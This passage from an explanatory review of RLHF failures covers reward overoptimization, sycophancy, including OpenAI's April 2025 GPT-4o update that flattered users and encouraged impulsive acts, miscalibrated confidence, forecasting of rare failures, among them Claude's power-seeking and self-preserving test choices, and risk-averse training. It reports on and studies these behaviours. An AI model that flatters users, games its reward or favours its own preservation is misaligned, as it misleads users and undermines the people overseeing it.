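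*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* added the amount of preference data to the law. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The extended law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n and direct reweighting by the formula for the optimum. This supports the original pattern with newer models, but the judge is still a model. If human raters prefer answers that aren't good for them, neither experiment would show it.

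Much recent work tries to delay the peak. One approach is to average several reward models, since their errors may differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this works, and also shows that the effect of a flawed reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Another approach is to collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a training run into $k$ rounds with a fresh reward model each time would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final true score. That calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

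*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need to both limit how far training shifts the model and improve the reward. Limiting the shift doesn't fix a bad reward, and even a better reward can fail under enough optimization.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is false. If a user asks for Australia's capital and adds "I think the answer is Sydney", a sycophantic model agrees instead of correcting them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes sycophancy more common.

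Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers to such a prompt that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among the rest. At the RLHF optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

If every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, $m_1$ is about 7.4 times $m_0$ at $\beta = 0.25$. A model that agreed 30% of the time before RLHF would agree 76% of the time after it, while one that agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7%. The shift is therefore much smaller for a model that already gave the correct facts almost every time.

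Because the averages are exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate them when $\beta$ is small. So training could increase sycophancy even if corrections scored higher on average, provided the top-scoring answers were flattering.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. In their analysis, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For example, raters might favor the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, and the reward favors corrections overall.

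They also measured the bias in public reward models. For each question with a false belief added, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then compared the average rewards. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, where corrections scored higher. RLHF therefore doesn't increase agreement on every prompt, although the PPO model they tested was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

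They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or 0 if that is negative. In the example above it is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap. The model would still agree 30% of the time, since the penalty prevents only the increase. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal penalty in training.

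### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

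OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

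OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off," but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. A trial that measures which model users like can't easily detect a model that has learned to please them too much. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

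The episode is good evidence that changing the rewards can affect typical answers on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. But it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. That person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt, which a separate rater often won't.

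### Wrong answers with high confidence

Wrong answers do more harm when nothing signals that they are doubtful. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Researchers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence.

The reweighting formula shows how RLHF can worsen calibration. Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% probability and another 40%, and these match how often each answer is right. If raters also prefer the first answer 60% of the time, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ raises its probability to 99%, though it is still right only 60% of the time. Because the model now almost always gives the likelier answer, its accuracy on a single try rises from 52% to about 60%.

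*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. Most of their mistakes had low probabilities, which correctly marked those answers as unreliable. After post-training, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the models gave some invented answers a probability of 95% or more. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the miscalibration came from preference training.

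The reward is one likely cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favor confident answers whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also points to benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. It concludes that standard training still damages calibration, largely because developers optimize accuracy and rarely measure calibration.

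The damage is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning left the average calibration error at 0.135, while another round of SFT reduced it to 0.034. For tasks with written-out answers, the training examples were the model's own correct answers, to avoid disturbing its style and abilities.

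Users can also ask a model how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reviews evidence that these stated estimates are better calibrated than a post-trained model's token probabilities, although both tend to be overconfident. Checking whether a model repeats its answer when asked several times is a poor substitute, because a model that repeats a misconception will look certain. This is why majority voting lowered Olmo 3's accuracy on TruthfulQA.

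### One in a million, a billion times

Now suppose the reward is right and a bad answer has become very rare. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million times will give about 1,000 of them in a billion answers. A test of 1,000 answers has only a 0.1% chance of catching one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million test answers without a failure.

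Sampling can't distinguish between two rates when both are so low that the output is unlikely to appear in the test at all. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the observed rate will almost always be zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

The RLHF optimum makes such answers rarer but never eliminates them. If a bad answer has a probability of one in a thousand before RLHF and its reward is 2 below that of the others, the optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ makes it about 3,000 times rarer, or one in 3 million. If the reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer the same as the others, its probability stays at one in a thousand.

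In practice, training is as unlikely to sample very rare bad answers as very rare good ones, so any improvement has to carry over from similar but more common failures. Very rare bad answers also barely affect the average reward. A one-in-a-million answer with a reward of −100 lowers it by only 0.0001.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if the test produces none. Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts, so the researchers study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

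If $p$ is a prompt's probability of producing the behavior, Jones and colleagues find that $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt tends to follow a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves $-\log p$, so the forecast probability for the riskiest prompt is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, in 10,000 prompts and $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, in 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

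The method was tested on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes the figure was 72%, and some of the misses were large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The first method also did well at forecasting how often Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions when given different standing instructions.

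To save computation, most of the misuse tests measured only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would exceed a 50% failure rate were correct 75% of the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, so going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones, a millionfold increase, would extend the trend far beyond the tested range. The forecasts also rely on real users sending the same kinds of prompts as the test, but people trying to misuse a model will adapt their prompts.

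Small risks can also add up when no single prompt is especially risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad answer.

Developers need examples of a model's failures to fix them, but forecasts only estimate how often the failures will occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events by sampling among the model's internal activations, which could supply better inputs for such forecasts. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of an unwanted behavior. None of them was both efficient and faithful to how the model produces the behavior, even when a simple text pattern defined it. No earlier training method beat the baseline of sampling until the behavior appears and then training a copy of the model on the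 results. This baseline needs about a million samples to find each example of a one-in-a-million failure.

### Training on the worst answers

Ordinary RLHF maximizes the average reward, so slight improvements to many answers can outweigh one terrible answer. Risk-averse training instead maximizes the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. For example, a model that scores 8 on 99 answers and 0 on one has a higher average (7.92) than a model that always scores 7.8. But the first model's worst 5% of answers average 6.4, so risk-averse training would favor the second.

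Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) built this into PPO in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Training starts with all the sampled answers, so that the model learns what good ones look like, then gradually drops the highest-scoring ones until only the worst fraction remains. They trained GPT-2 to finish movie reviews positively and to continue internet comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better.

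| | Movie reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| SFT | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training improved scores on the hardest prompts in all three tasks, while variety in wording stayed similar. It made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, raising perplexity from 44.3 to 47.4. The movie result varied considerably across the three training runs, but risk-averse training also scored higher than ordinary RLHF in one run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model (−1.11 versus −1.51).

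These scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst answer to a given prompt is. Training that focuses on the worst cases also still needs a good reward. One prompt in the experiment was the start of a review that called a movie awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting." The risk-averse model continued that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would watch the movie over and over. This continuation scored much higher than the ordinary RLHF model's mixed review, though it makes little sense after such an opening.

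Risk-averse training also learns only from the failures it samples. It gives more weight to bad answers in a batch, but a one-in-a-million failure will usually not be there. The results come from small and old models. They support using the method against fairly common bad answers, but its value against very rare ones in current assistants is unknown.

### How consistent current models are

Failures are still easy to find in the best current systems with tests designed to expose them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of sixteen correct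 answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got every answer right in only 86% of groups. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under this stricter standard. All five solved at least one question in every group. The stricter standard widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the stricter standard.

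If errors occurred at random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Voting over several answers could fix many of the occasional errors but none of the repeated ones.

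The exam doesn't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions (one per group) correctly.

The exam also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because it tested only finished models, which differ in pretraining, post-training and how long they reason before answering. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which may have little to do with preference training. More reasoning made Google's Gemini 4 Carbon more consistent on math and symbol tasks, raising its strict score from 55% to 97.5%, but raised its score on vision tasks by only 3 points.
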